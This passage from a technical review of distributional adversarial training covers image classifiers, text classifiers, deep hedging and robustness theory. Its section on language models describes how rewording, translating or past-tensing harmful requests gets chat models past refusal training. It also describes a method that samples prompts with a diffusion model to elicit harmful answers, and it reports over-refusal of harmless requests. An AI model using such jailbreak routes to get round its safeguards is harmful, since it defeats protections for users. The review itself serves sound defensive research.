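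These low accuracies do not require extreme perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the $W_2$ attack flips the predictions for 59% of the test images. If it uses its whole budget, it moves these images by a root-mean-square distance of about 10.4/255, only moderately larger than the usual radius. The true accuracy may be lower, because the search stops at $4\epsilon$ and can miss closer errors.

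### Does an attack waste transport?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues look for a different kind of waste. They charge the adversary a price $\lambda$ for the squared $W_2$ distance and attack with a map $T$ that sends each training image $x_i$ to $T(x_i)$. If $Q_T$ is the distribution of the attacked images and $P_N$ that of the originals, the Monge gap of the map is

$$M(T)=\frac1N\sum_i\|T(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2-W_2^2(P_N,Q_T).$$

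If the gap is positive, pairing the same originals and destinations differently would lower the transport cost. The adversary could reach $Q_T$ at that lower cost, so the attack falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda M(T)$. An optimal map therefore has a gap of zero, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

Running gradient ascent separately on each point can move the points farther than necessary to reach the same losses. In one example, two points start at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ on a loss surface with two hills and climb to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$, respectively. Swapping their destinations lowers the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0 without changing the losses.

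The paper proposes two methods to remove the gap. One, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between gradient ascent and reassignment. After a few ascent steps on every image in a batch, each image $x_i$ is assigned the current point $z$ in the batch that maximizes $\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|_2^2$. Several images can share the same point, and ascent then continues from the assigned points. This lets an image stuck near a poor local maximum move to a better one reached from another image. As the batch size grows, the result approaches the global optimum for any $\lambda$, if the data have positive density everywhere. In 3,072 dimensions, however, the batches would have to be impossibly large.

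The other method, ICNN-DRO, trains a neural network to produce the attack. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the gradient of a convex function. By Brenier's theorem, optimal transport from a distribution with a density always has this form. The adversary is therefore the gradient of an input-convex neural network, whose output is guaranteed to be convex because it uses only positive weights between layers and convex, non-decreasing activation functions. Training alternates between several ascent steps for this network and one descent step for the classifier.

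The CIFAR-10 results below use an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. Particle ascent is the separate gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues. WFR is a sampling method based on Gibbs distributions, and the plain network is an adversary without the convexity constraint.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 s |
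| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 s |
| WFR | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 0.00563 | 6,396 s |
| Plain network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 0.00325 | 11,051 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 s |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 s |

ICNN-DRO is 7.5 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. Its accuracy is only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under the PGD attack, so there is no sign of the masking that affected feature scattering. Both new methods also have higher average accuracy than ordinary training on artificially corrupted images, unlike the other robust methods.

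It is harder to say why the methods work. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the two most robust classifiers have the smallest gaps. But among the other methods, WFR has both the largest gap and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. The gaps are also very small. If PGD training used the test radius of 0.5, its average squared move was at most 0.25, and its gap of 0.00081 is about 0.3% of that maximum. Closing such a small gap seems unlikely to add seven points of accuracy.

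There is little room for this kind of waste with photographs. If no image moves further than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the dataset, every attacked image is still closest to its own original, so the gap is exactly zero. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random photographs are nearly 20 apart, while an attack moves each one by only around 0.5. Reassignment should therefore matter only for near-duplicates, unless the penalty on movement is so low that images can move much further.

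Labels complicate the theory too. Suppose a cat is at $-0.1$ on a line, a truck at $0.1$, and the decision boundary at 0. The best attack moves each image just across the boundary, so the two swap sides. Exchanging their destinations would shorten both moves, but then neither image would be misclassified. When labels are fixed, as in this experiment, an optimal attack needs a gap of zero only within each class. A convex adversary that ignores labels could not carry out this attack.

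The gains may have other causes. Multi-start particle ascent repeats the ascent phase in every round, so it can take many more gradient steps than ordinary particle ascent, and it takes nearly three times as long to train. Particle ascent with the same number of steps would be a fairer baseline. ICNN-DRO is initialised close to the identity map and uses step sizes that adapt to the network's curvature. Its 13-point lead over the plain network measures the effect of convexity only if the plain network was also trained with both.

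The baselines are also weak. All 19 $L_2$-trained networks that Bai and colleagues list from RobustBench keep at least 66% accuracy at this radius, compared with 57.7% for ICNN-DRO. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for the best possible accuracy and say that their adversaries can be combined with other techniques. It is an open question whether the gain would remain in a stronger training recipe.

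The geometry can matter more in their control experiment, where a policy learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The adversary changes only the pole's mass and length, so the training samples densely fill a two-dimensional region. There are also no class labels to keep fixed. The policy trained with ICNN-DRO balanced the pole longest in every test environment, including ones with heavier poles and stronger gravity than in training, and multi-start particle ascent came second.

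## Uses in language models, text classifiers and finance

Adversarial training needs a definition of a small change, which is easy to give for pixel values. But there is no obvious halfway point between two words, and a market path has no fixed label that a change must preserve. The three applications below are also distributional in different senses. The language-model method samples more widely from the data distribution, the text-classification method matches batches, and the finance method shifts the data distribution within a set Wasserstein distance. None of them matches the neighbourhood of a single input to that of its adversarial example.

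### More varied prompts for language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but rewording a request often gets the model to comply. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words. Because embeddings are continuous, CAT can use gradients to find these perturbations, as PGD does. Models trained this way resist many optimised attacks but may still comply when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

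Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute these failures to training sets that cover too little of natural language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model called LLaDA to write new prompts. An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also start from a response and sample prompts that might have led to it. Training works as follows:

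1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, fix a harmful response and sample 1,000 prompts for it.
2. Try the prompts on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers.
3. Perturb the embeddings of each prompt to make the harmful response more probable and a refusal less probable.
4. Update the weights to do the opposite, with a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests.

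With $g(x\mid y)$ for the diffusion model's distribution of prompts $x$ given a harmful response $y$, and $r$ for the refusal, the adversarial part of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim g(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta\;\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

The method uses a distribution only to sample prompts. The inner maximization finds a single perturbation for each prompt, and the method doesn't compare or match the neighbourhoods around prompts. The closest equivalent for images is training on synthetic photographs, as the leading RobustBench networks do. The perturbations have no effective size limit, so the number of ascent steps determines the strength of the attack.

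Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 100 behaviours from a different benchmark. The table gives the share of behaviours for which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. The last column instead gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test that the model answered. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both embedding perturbations and altered text.

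| Model and training | Gradient-optimised prompts | Random text edits | Diffusion-sampled prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama, CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama, MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama, new prompts without perturbations | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama, DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
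| Qwen, original | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, CAT | 9% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, MixAT | 5% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen, DAT | 5% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Two other defences for Llama, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, each failed on 94% of behaviours under at least one attack.

Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from the attack that uses diffusion-sampled prompts, which the attacker generates by the same method as the defender. Against the other attacks, DAT is about as robust as CAT and MixAT. Hu and colleagues report no test on translated or past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated the method, so it is unclear how far the wider coverage extends. The listed training settings also differ between methods. On Qwen, for example, DAT used 40 ascent steps and CAT used 20.

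DAT made the models more robust but less useful. After training, both answered only 46.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a fall of about 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Scores on tests of general knowledge fell less. Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions didn't change noticeably, while Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, and its score on an easier set of science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT so that Llama answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was only about as robust as models trained with earlier methods.

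Raising the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success of diffusion-sampled attacks on Llama from 54% to 22%, with little change on XSTest. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal XSTest scores, the model resisted 78% of these attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

That second result fits poorly with the theorem offered in support of DAT. Under the theorem, the expected losses on the diffusion model's prompts and on the true ones differ by at most $2Mt$ if the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$ and the two prompt distributions are on average within total variation distance $t$ of each other. But the theorem applies to prompts straight from the diffusion model, whereas DAT keeps only the top 1.6%. The bound is also uninformative unless $t$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues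 don't estimate $t$.

### Matching clean and reworded text

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a batch method like those for images, but its perturbations replace whole words. Formento, Feng and colleagues argue that a substitution moves an embedding much further than the radius of the small balls used in most embedding-based training. Before training, they therefore run an existing word-substitution attack on a tenth of the training texts. They then train the classifier to reduce its cross-entropy on clean texts plus a distance between the features of clean and altered texts. The features of each text are a single vector of 768 numbers.

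They compared three distances between distributions. Optimal transport uses a Sinkhorn approximation, as in feature scattering. CORAL compares only the covariance matrices of the two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $k$ like the one in SVGD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from the clean features and $v$ and $v'$ from the altered ones. If all clean features are at 0, all altered ones are at 1 and the kernel width is 1, the squared MMD is $1+1-2\cdot0.607\approx0.79$ and the Wasserstein distance is 1. CORAL gives zero, because shifting a cloud doesn't change its covariance.

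This insensitivity to shifts may explain why CORAL did worst of the three. The table shows how accurately BERT, a widely used language network, classifies film reviews as positive or negative under attack. All the defences trained on substitutions from counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. The columns show where the attacker's substitutes came from.

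| Training | WordNet thesaurus | Language model | Counter-fitted embeddings | GloVe embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Cross-entropy on altered texts | 25.8% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Euclidean distance | 14.6% | 26.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| CORAL | 27.0% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Optimal transport | 37.4% | 35.6% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| MMD | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

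Clean accuracy was 85.8% with MMD and 86.0% without a defence. Formento and colleagues found optimal transport unstable and effective only in a narrow range of settings. The Euclidean baseline failed, but it may not have paired each text with its own altered version, so its failure is weak evidence against pairwise penalties.

Robustness carried over well to other substitution methods. When the training substitutions came from any of the other three sources, accuracy in each column stayed within about three points of the MMD row. The network can't just have memorised word pairs, because two sources shared, on average, only 1.6% to 10.4% of their combined suggestions for a word.

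In one clear exception, on AG News (a set of news articles in four categories), training BERT with MMD on WordNet substitutions lowered its accuracy under the WordNet attack to 45.0%, from 56.2% for the undefended network. Training on any of the other three sources raised accuracy under that attack to at least 75%.

The gains also shrank when the attacker searched differently. With the same source of substitutes, the defended network's accuracy on film reviews fell from 39.0% to 28.2% under beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at once, and to 27.4% under a fuller greedy search. The undefended network scored 15.6% under beam search and 10.2% under the fuller greedy search. Each result comes from a single training run and 500 test texts.

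Formento and colleagues acknowledge that MMD doesn't use labels. Like the pooled distances for images, it therefore can't detect an exact swap between classes. OTJR also trains on the correct labels of its adversarial images, but SemRoDe has no such term for altered texts. SemRoDe probably works because real substitutions seldom produce exact swaps. In two-dimensional plots of the undefended network's features, many altered texts formed their own clusters.

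The MMD networks also kept their first eleven layers frozen, while the network trained with cross-entropy on the same altered texts did not, so the distance may not account for the whole gain. Training a network with cross-entropy and the same layers frozen would separate the effect of the distance from that of freezing.

### Deep hedging

A bank that sells an option must pay the buyer an amount that depends on future prices, and it can trade the underlying stock to offset this risk. Suppose it charges 5 for a call option that pays the amount by which the final stock price exceeds 100. If the bank holds half a share while the price rises from 100 to 110, it gains 5 on the stock and pays out 10, so it breaks even. Deep hedging trains neural networks to choose the holding on each trading date. The training objective measures the risk of the bank's final profit or loss over many price paths.

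Distributional robustness suits this problem because the future path is drawn from an unknown distribution. The strategy can fail because the simulator's parameters are slightly wrong or the market changes, even if nobody tampers with a particular path. There is also no label that a large perturbation could make wrong, since the loss uses the option's payoff on the perturbed path.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, let an adversary move the distribution of training paths within a $W_p$ budget. The distance between two paths is the largest price difference on any date. As in the attack of Bai and colleagues, the loss gradients determine how far each path moves. The stronger of two multi-step versions represents each perturbed path as

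$$\hat S_i=S_i+r_i\,v_i,$$

where $r_i\ge0$ is the path's share of the budget and every entry of $v_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Each of 20 steps updates the sizes and directions separately, then rescales the perturbations to fit the budget. As with images, the attack becomes pointwise as $p$ goes to infinity.

The main experiments use the Heston model, in which volatility changes randomly over time, and measure the average loss in the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). At a radius of 0.05, the attack raised an ordinary strategy's loss from 1.93 to 2.15, although the paths' autocorrelations changed by less than 0.005.

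Adversarial training also helped on paths that nobody had attacked. The table gives the average loss on a million new paths from the same model, when the training attack could change both prices and volatility:

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

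The benefit is large with few paths and shrinks almost to nothing as the number of paths grows. The best radius fell from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000, as expected if the budget compensates for the gap between the sample and the true distribution. Results were similar when the test model's parameters differed by up to 10% from those in training. In the simpler Black-Scholes model, which has constant volatility, the gain with 5,000 paths was only about 0.1%.

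These results suggest that adversarial training mainly prevents overfitting here. He and colleagues don't compare it with simpler remedies, such as early stopping or adding random noise to the paths. They also don't compare the shared budget with pointwise training, so we can't tell from the experiments whether sharing matters. Adversarial training on 100,000 Heston paths took about 10 hours, roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

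On real prices, whether adversarial training reduced risk depended on the simulator. He and colleagues fitted models to five large American stocks up to March 2020 and tested the strategies on 300 windows of 30 trading days from the following 19 months. With fixed parameters, adversarial training reduced the measured risk for all five stocks, for Microsoft from 0.327 to 0.189. With parameters drawn from their historical range, it increased the risk slightly for all five. The windows overlap heavily, since the period has room for only about 13 separate ones.

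A follow-up gives the adversary a second way to change the distribution. In Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, it can also make damaging paths more probable without moving them. For small budgets, and with one common measure of the change in probabilities (the $\chi^2$ divergence), the worst expected loss is approximately

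$$\bar\ell+\epsilon\Upsilon+s\sqrt b,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, $\epsilon\Upsilon$ is the effect of moving paths, $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss across paths and $b$ is the reweighting budget. Suppose two equally likely paths have losses of 1 and 3. With $b=0.25$ and no movement, the adversary can change their probabilities to 25% and 75%, which raises the expected loss from 2 to 2.5.

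Schneider and colleagues tested this on a simulated market whose parameters drift over time. In the most distant test period, ordinary training had a CVaR of 8.99. Reweighting alone reduced it by 9.6%, moving paths alone by 13.1%, and the two together by 19.2%. Giving recent training paths more weight lowered the combined method's CVaR only from 7.27 to 7.22, a difference well within the variation between runs. In ten comparisons using models fitted to real stock prices, the combined method had lower test risk than ordinary training in six and the same risk in three.

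The ordinary Wasserstein distance has a weakness when decisions are made over time, because it doesn't account for when information becomes available. In one model, a stock costs 100 today and will cost either 90 or 110 tomorrow. In a second model, today's price is 99.99 before a fall and 100.01 before a rise. The models are only 0.01 apart, but a trader in the second can tell from today's price whether the stock will rise or fall. The hedging attacks compute each day's change from the loss on the whole path, so they could introduce similar clues about later prices. A network might learn to use these clues even though real prices don't contain them, much like label leaking in image classifiers.

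Jiang and Obłój (2024), in *Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization*, exclude couplings that use future information. To first order, this replaces the loss derivative for each date with its expected value given the information available by that date. *First order Martingale model risk and semi-static hedging* (2024) cites earlier work showing that this kind of distance suits dynamic problems better, but also analyses the ordinary distance. Neither of the two deep-hedging methods imposes this restriction, so its effect on their results is unknown.

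## How well the gains hold on new images and under stronger attacks

Earlier sections used several measures of robustness, and two networks can rank differently depending on the measure. Training methods usually do best on the measure closest to their objective.

### Two networks and five scores

Suppose networks A and B both classify every clean image correctly. A random perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball with a radius of 8 brightness steps.

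- **Network A** can be fooled inside the ball on half of the images. The nearest error is 7 steps away, and 20% of random perturbations cause one. For the other half, the nearest error is 9 steps away. The loss is 0.1 on correct answers and 1 on wrong ones.
- **Network B** can be fooled inside the ball on 60% of the images. The nearest error is again 7 steps away, but only 1% of random perturbations cause one. For the other 40%, the nearest error is 40 steps away. The loss is 0.5 on correct answers and 1 on wrong ones.

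| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the worst point of each ball | 50% | 40% |
| Expected loss under random perturbations (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy under random perturbations | 90% | 99.4% |
| Images with at most 5% damaging perturbations | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy under a shared $W_1$ budget of 8 | 0% | 30.5% |

A is better on the first two measures and B on the other three. Against A, flipping every image takes an average move of 8, which is exactly the budget. Against B, flipping the vulnerable images uses 4.2 of the budget, and the remaining 3.8 is enough to move only 9.5% of the data a distance of 40.

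ADT minimises expected loss under an adversarial distribution. This loss is especially hard to compare between networks because the adversary fits a new distribution to each one. A low value may only mean that the adversary failed to find a distribution with high loss.

### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train for the fourth measure in the table. An image counts as robust at tolerance $\eta$ if the classifier gives the correct label for at least a share $1-\eta$ of random perturbations. The matching loss is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\eta$ of perturbations. This is hard to optimise, so they minimise an upper bound, the CVaR, which averages the loss over the worst share $\eta$:

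$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_a\Big\{a+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(0,\ell(\delta)-a)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose that of 100 perturbations, 95 have a loss of 0.1, four a loss of 1 and one a loss of 3. At a tolerance of 5%, the exact measure leaves out the five worst and gives 0.1, while the CVaR averages those five and gives 1.4. Pointwise training would use 3. The algorithm estimates the CVaR from random draws and never computes a gradient with respect to the pixels.

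Probabilistic robustness is much easier to achieve than worst-case robustness in high dimensions. For linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy shrinks as $1/\sqrt D$ for any positive tolerance, where $D$ is the dimension, but does not vanish at zero tolerance. This is because random perturbations mostly point in irrelevant directions. In 3,072 dimensions, 95% of uniform draws from a Euclidean ball move an input towards the decision boundary by less than 3% of the radius, while the worst perturbation moves it by the whole radius.

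The results on CIFAR-10 show the same separation:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Langevin sampling | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training has the highest probabilistic robustness but almost no robustness to PGD. The tilted loss, $\tau\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\tau}]$ with the average taken over random perturbations, equals the value that an entropy-regularised adversary achieves when the penalty is KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Training on the tilted loss gives poor results under PGD, which suggests that the robustness of methods such as ADT comes largely from the gradient search, although a lower temperature might have improved the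 tilted loss's results.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, reach the opposite conclusion about which training to use. They compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that pointwise training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. But they score only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying their scores by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images, shown in the last column for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

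| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Robust to 99% of noise, among correct images | Among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 81.9% |

When all images are counted, training on uniform noise does best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because they don't think a network that is consistently wrong should count as robust. But Robey and colleagues' definition requires the prediction to match the true label, so these images already count as failures. Excluding them favours networks that get the hard images wrong from the start.

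Pointwise training has a clear advantage under stronger noise. At a radius of 0.12, about four times the training radius, average accuracy over all images is about 80% for PGD training and 66% for noise training.

The choice of attack also matters. The CVaR network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0% under an attack with a margin loss and the same number of steps.

*PRBench* includes one method, AT-PR, that uses the neighbourhood of the adversarial example. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the endpoint surrounded by the largest region of errors. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower, so using the neighbourhood did not improve worst-case robustness here.

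### Robust overfitting

Long adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell 7.75 points between its peak and the end of training. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

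TRADES overfits less, with accuracy falling from 53.54% to 51.07%. The shared Wasserstein budget does little to prevent overfitting, since a network trained with it still lost 6.63 points.

A small gap between accuracy on training and test images does not necessarily mean that a network is robust. In *PRBench*, the gap under 20-step PGD was 25.0 points for PGD training, 16.1 for TRADES and zero for ordinary training. The ordinary network has no gap because it fails on attacked images in both sets.

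The benchmark's gaps in probabilistic robustness between training and test images are harder to interpret. PGD training scores 99.63% on test images at a radius of 0.03, so its training score could be at most 0.37 points higher, yet the reported gap is 11.4 points. The gap is presumably computed over all images, so it would mostly measure overfitting in clean accuracy.

### Letting the adversary reweight the images

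Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting mainly to sampling error, meaning that a finite training set differs from the distribution it came from. Their method, statistically robust WDRO, therefore gives the adversary a second budget. The adversary first moves the data to a distribution $Q$ and then changes the probabilities to obtain $Q'$. The set of allowed distributions is

$$\big\{Q' : \text{there is a } Q \text{ with } W_p(P_N,Q)\le\epsilon \text{ and } D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q')\le b\big\}.$$

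In each training step, the algorithm finds perturbations with the learned-price method of Bui and colleagues. It then chooses weights $w_i$ for the $n$ images in the batch by solving

$$\max_w\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1}{n w_i}\le b,\qquad\sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1.$$

The images with the highest losses get the most weight, but no weight can reach zero, because the logarithm would be infinite. For two images with losses of 1 and 3, the paper's default budget of 0.1 gives weights of 0.29 and 0.71, which raises the batch loss from 2 to 2.43.

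The experiments include an earlier method, HR, which in this setting amounts to adding reweighting to pointwise training. This allows a rough separation of the two ingredients:

| Training method | Clean, last epoch | PGD-10, best epoch | PGD-10, last epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| Reweighting only (HR) | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% | 41.99% |
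| Shared budget only | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| Both | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

Using both ingredients cuts the drop after the peak from 7.75 points to 3.36 and gives the best results at the last epoch, but the peak is about a point lower than with PGD training. The peak is also lower with a larger network, WRN-28-10, at 53.87% compared with 55.64%. Anyone who stops training early would therefore do better with PGD training, at least under this attack. The paper has no AutoAttack results for the best checkpoints.

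Part of the gain also disappears under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD. Reweighting alone adds 2.2 points at the last epoch under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack. Adding reweighting to the shared budget gains 2.0 points under PGD and 1.3 under AutoAttack.

The last-epoch gain does not seem to come from a larger effective radius. PGD training at a radius of 10/255 ended with 82.32% accuracy on clean images and 43.17% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The combined method, trained at 8/255, had higher accuracy on both.

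### A bound that needs too many images

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for new images. With high probability, the expected loss under pointwise attacks of radius $\epsilon$ is at most the worst-case training loss, provided that the adversary in training has a slightly larger transport budget, $\epsilon+\epsilon'$. For $N$ training images, the probability that the bound fails is at most

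$$e^{-bN}\Big(\frac4s\Big)^m,\qquad s=\Big(\frac{\epsilon'}{\text{diameter}+1}\Big)^p.$$

The diameter is the largest distance between two possible inputs, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $s$ needed to cover all possible inputs. The bound holds for every setting of the network's weights at once and does not depend on the number of weights.

For CIFAR-10 with $b=0.1$, $p=1$, an extra budget of 8/255 and $L_\infty$ distances, ignoring labels, $s=4/255$ and the bound is informative only if about 900 balls can cover the images. Two photographs in the same ball could differ by at most 8 brightness steps at any pixel value. Photographs are almost never that similar, so the training images alone would need close to 50,000 balls.

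The paper argues that photographs occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values, an estimated 26 or so for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional set at this scale would still take on the order of $10^{39}$ balls. The theorem motivates reweighting but gives no usable guarantee for these networks.

### What the newer statistical theorems establish

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove a result in both directions. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any allowed classifier can achieve on the true distribution, and $V_N$ the lowest on $N$ independent samples. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then

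$$\Pr\big(V-V_N\ge 2C_N+u\big)\le e^{-2u^2N/M^2},$$

and the same holds for $V_N-V$. The term $C_N$ measures the complexity of the set of classifiers. A related theorem shows that the best classifier on the samples is close to the best on the true distribution.

These theorems cover a fixed attack radius, soft penalties that let perturbed images fall outside that radius, and, for classification, adversaries that also reweight the data. They assume the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Cross-entropy is bounded only if the network's scores are bounded.

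The random part of the error is small. With 50,000 images and a loss of at most 1, the probability that it exceeds $u=0.007$ is below 1%. The difficulty is $C_N$, which must shrink as the dataset grows. The 25-point gap for PGD training in *PRBench* suggests that $C_N$ is still large for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kim and Kwon prove central limit theorems for how the best achievable risk varies from one sample to another. As the number of images $N$ grows, this variation approaches a normal distribution whose spread shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many images halve the spread.

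Kim and Kwon's first theorem measures the variation around the average over samples of the same size, which may differ from the true risk. The second measures it around the true value, but only after adding noise to the data. Both theorems also require a dual problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove only when there are two classes and their distributions meet further conditions.

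The model behind these theorems is simpler than neural-network training. The learner may choose any measurable classifier, the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class, and the transport cost is smooth instead of a hard limit. Even in this simpler setting, with $N$ training images in $D\ge3$ dimensions, the bound on the extra risk for new data shrinks only like $N^{-1/D}$. If the data effectively have 26 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 67 million times as many images.

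A simpler model allows a direct comparison between shared and separate budgets. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that for linear regression with weights $v$ and errors $e_i$ on the training data, the worst squared loss under a $W_p$ budget is

$$\max_{r_i\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_i\big(|e_i|+r_i\|v\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_i r_i^p\le\epsilon^p,$$

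where $\|v\|_*$ is the largest change in the prediction from an input move of length 1. With $W_\infty$, every $r_i$ equals $\epsilon$ and this is pointwise training.

The prediction error at the training inputs shrinks at the same rate for every order from 2 to infinity. The rate is $1/\sqrt N$ in general and $1/N$ for sparse problems under further conditions. In this model, sharing the budget therefore does not improve the rate over pointwise training.

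### What the methods cost

Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to gradients with respect to the image. The table lists the number of these gradients per image and training step, assuming ten ascent steps where a method uses them. Each time is relative to PGD training in the same paper, so times are only roughly comparable across rows.

| Training method | Image gradients | Relative time |
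|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0 | 0.1 |
| CVaR on random draws | 0 | 2.0 |
| PGD training | 10 | 1 |
| Langevin sampling, one chain | 10 | – |
| ADT, Gaussian per image, five draws | 50 | almost 5 |
| SVGD, four particles | 40 | – |
| Shared budget, learned price | 10 | 1.12 |
| Shared budget with reweighting | 10 | 1.13 |
| AT-PR, several PGD runs | 10 per run | 5.3 |

Particle methods also take longer to update the weights because they train the classifier on every particle. The generator versions of ADT avoid most of the extra computation.

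In *PRBench*, an epoch took 61 seconds with CVaR and 30 with PGD training, which contradicts Robey and colleagues' claim that their CVaR method takes much less computation than adversarial training. CVaR needs no image gradients, but it runs many random perturbations through the network, and the number of draws and threshold updates determines the total computation.

Extra computation does not guarantee a better result. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, slightly above GLOT-DR's 49.94%. The only method that did better in the paper's comparison was a multi-step one that used several times the computation.

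### The leading robust networks

The best scores on RobustBench come from pointwise adversarial training combined with more data, larger networks and changes to the architecture. As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader is the network trained on 300 million synthetic images. None of the leading entries discussed here trains on adversarial distributions, interacting particles or a shared Wasserstein budget.

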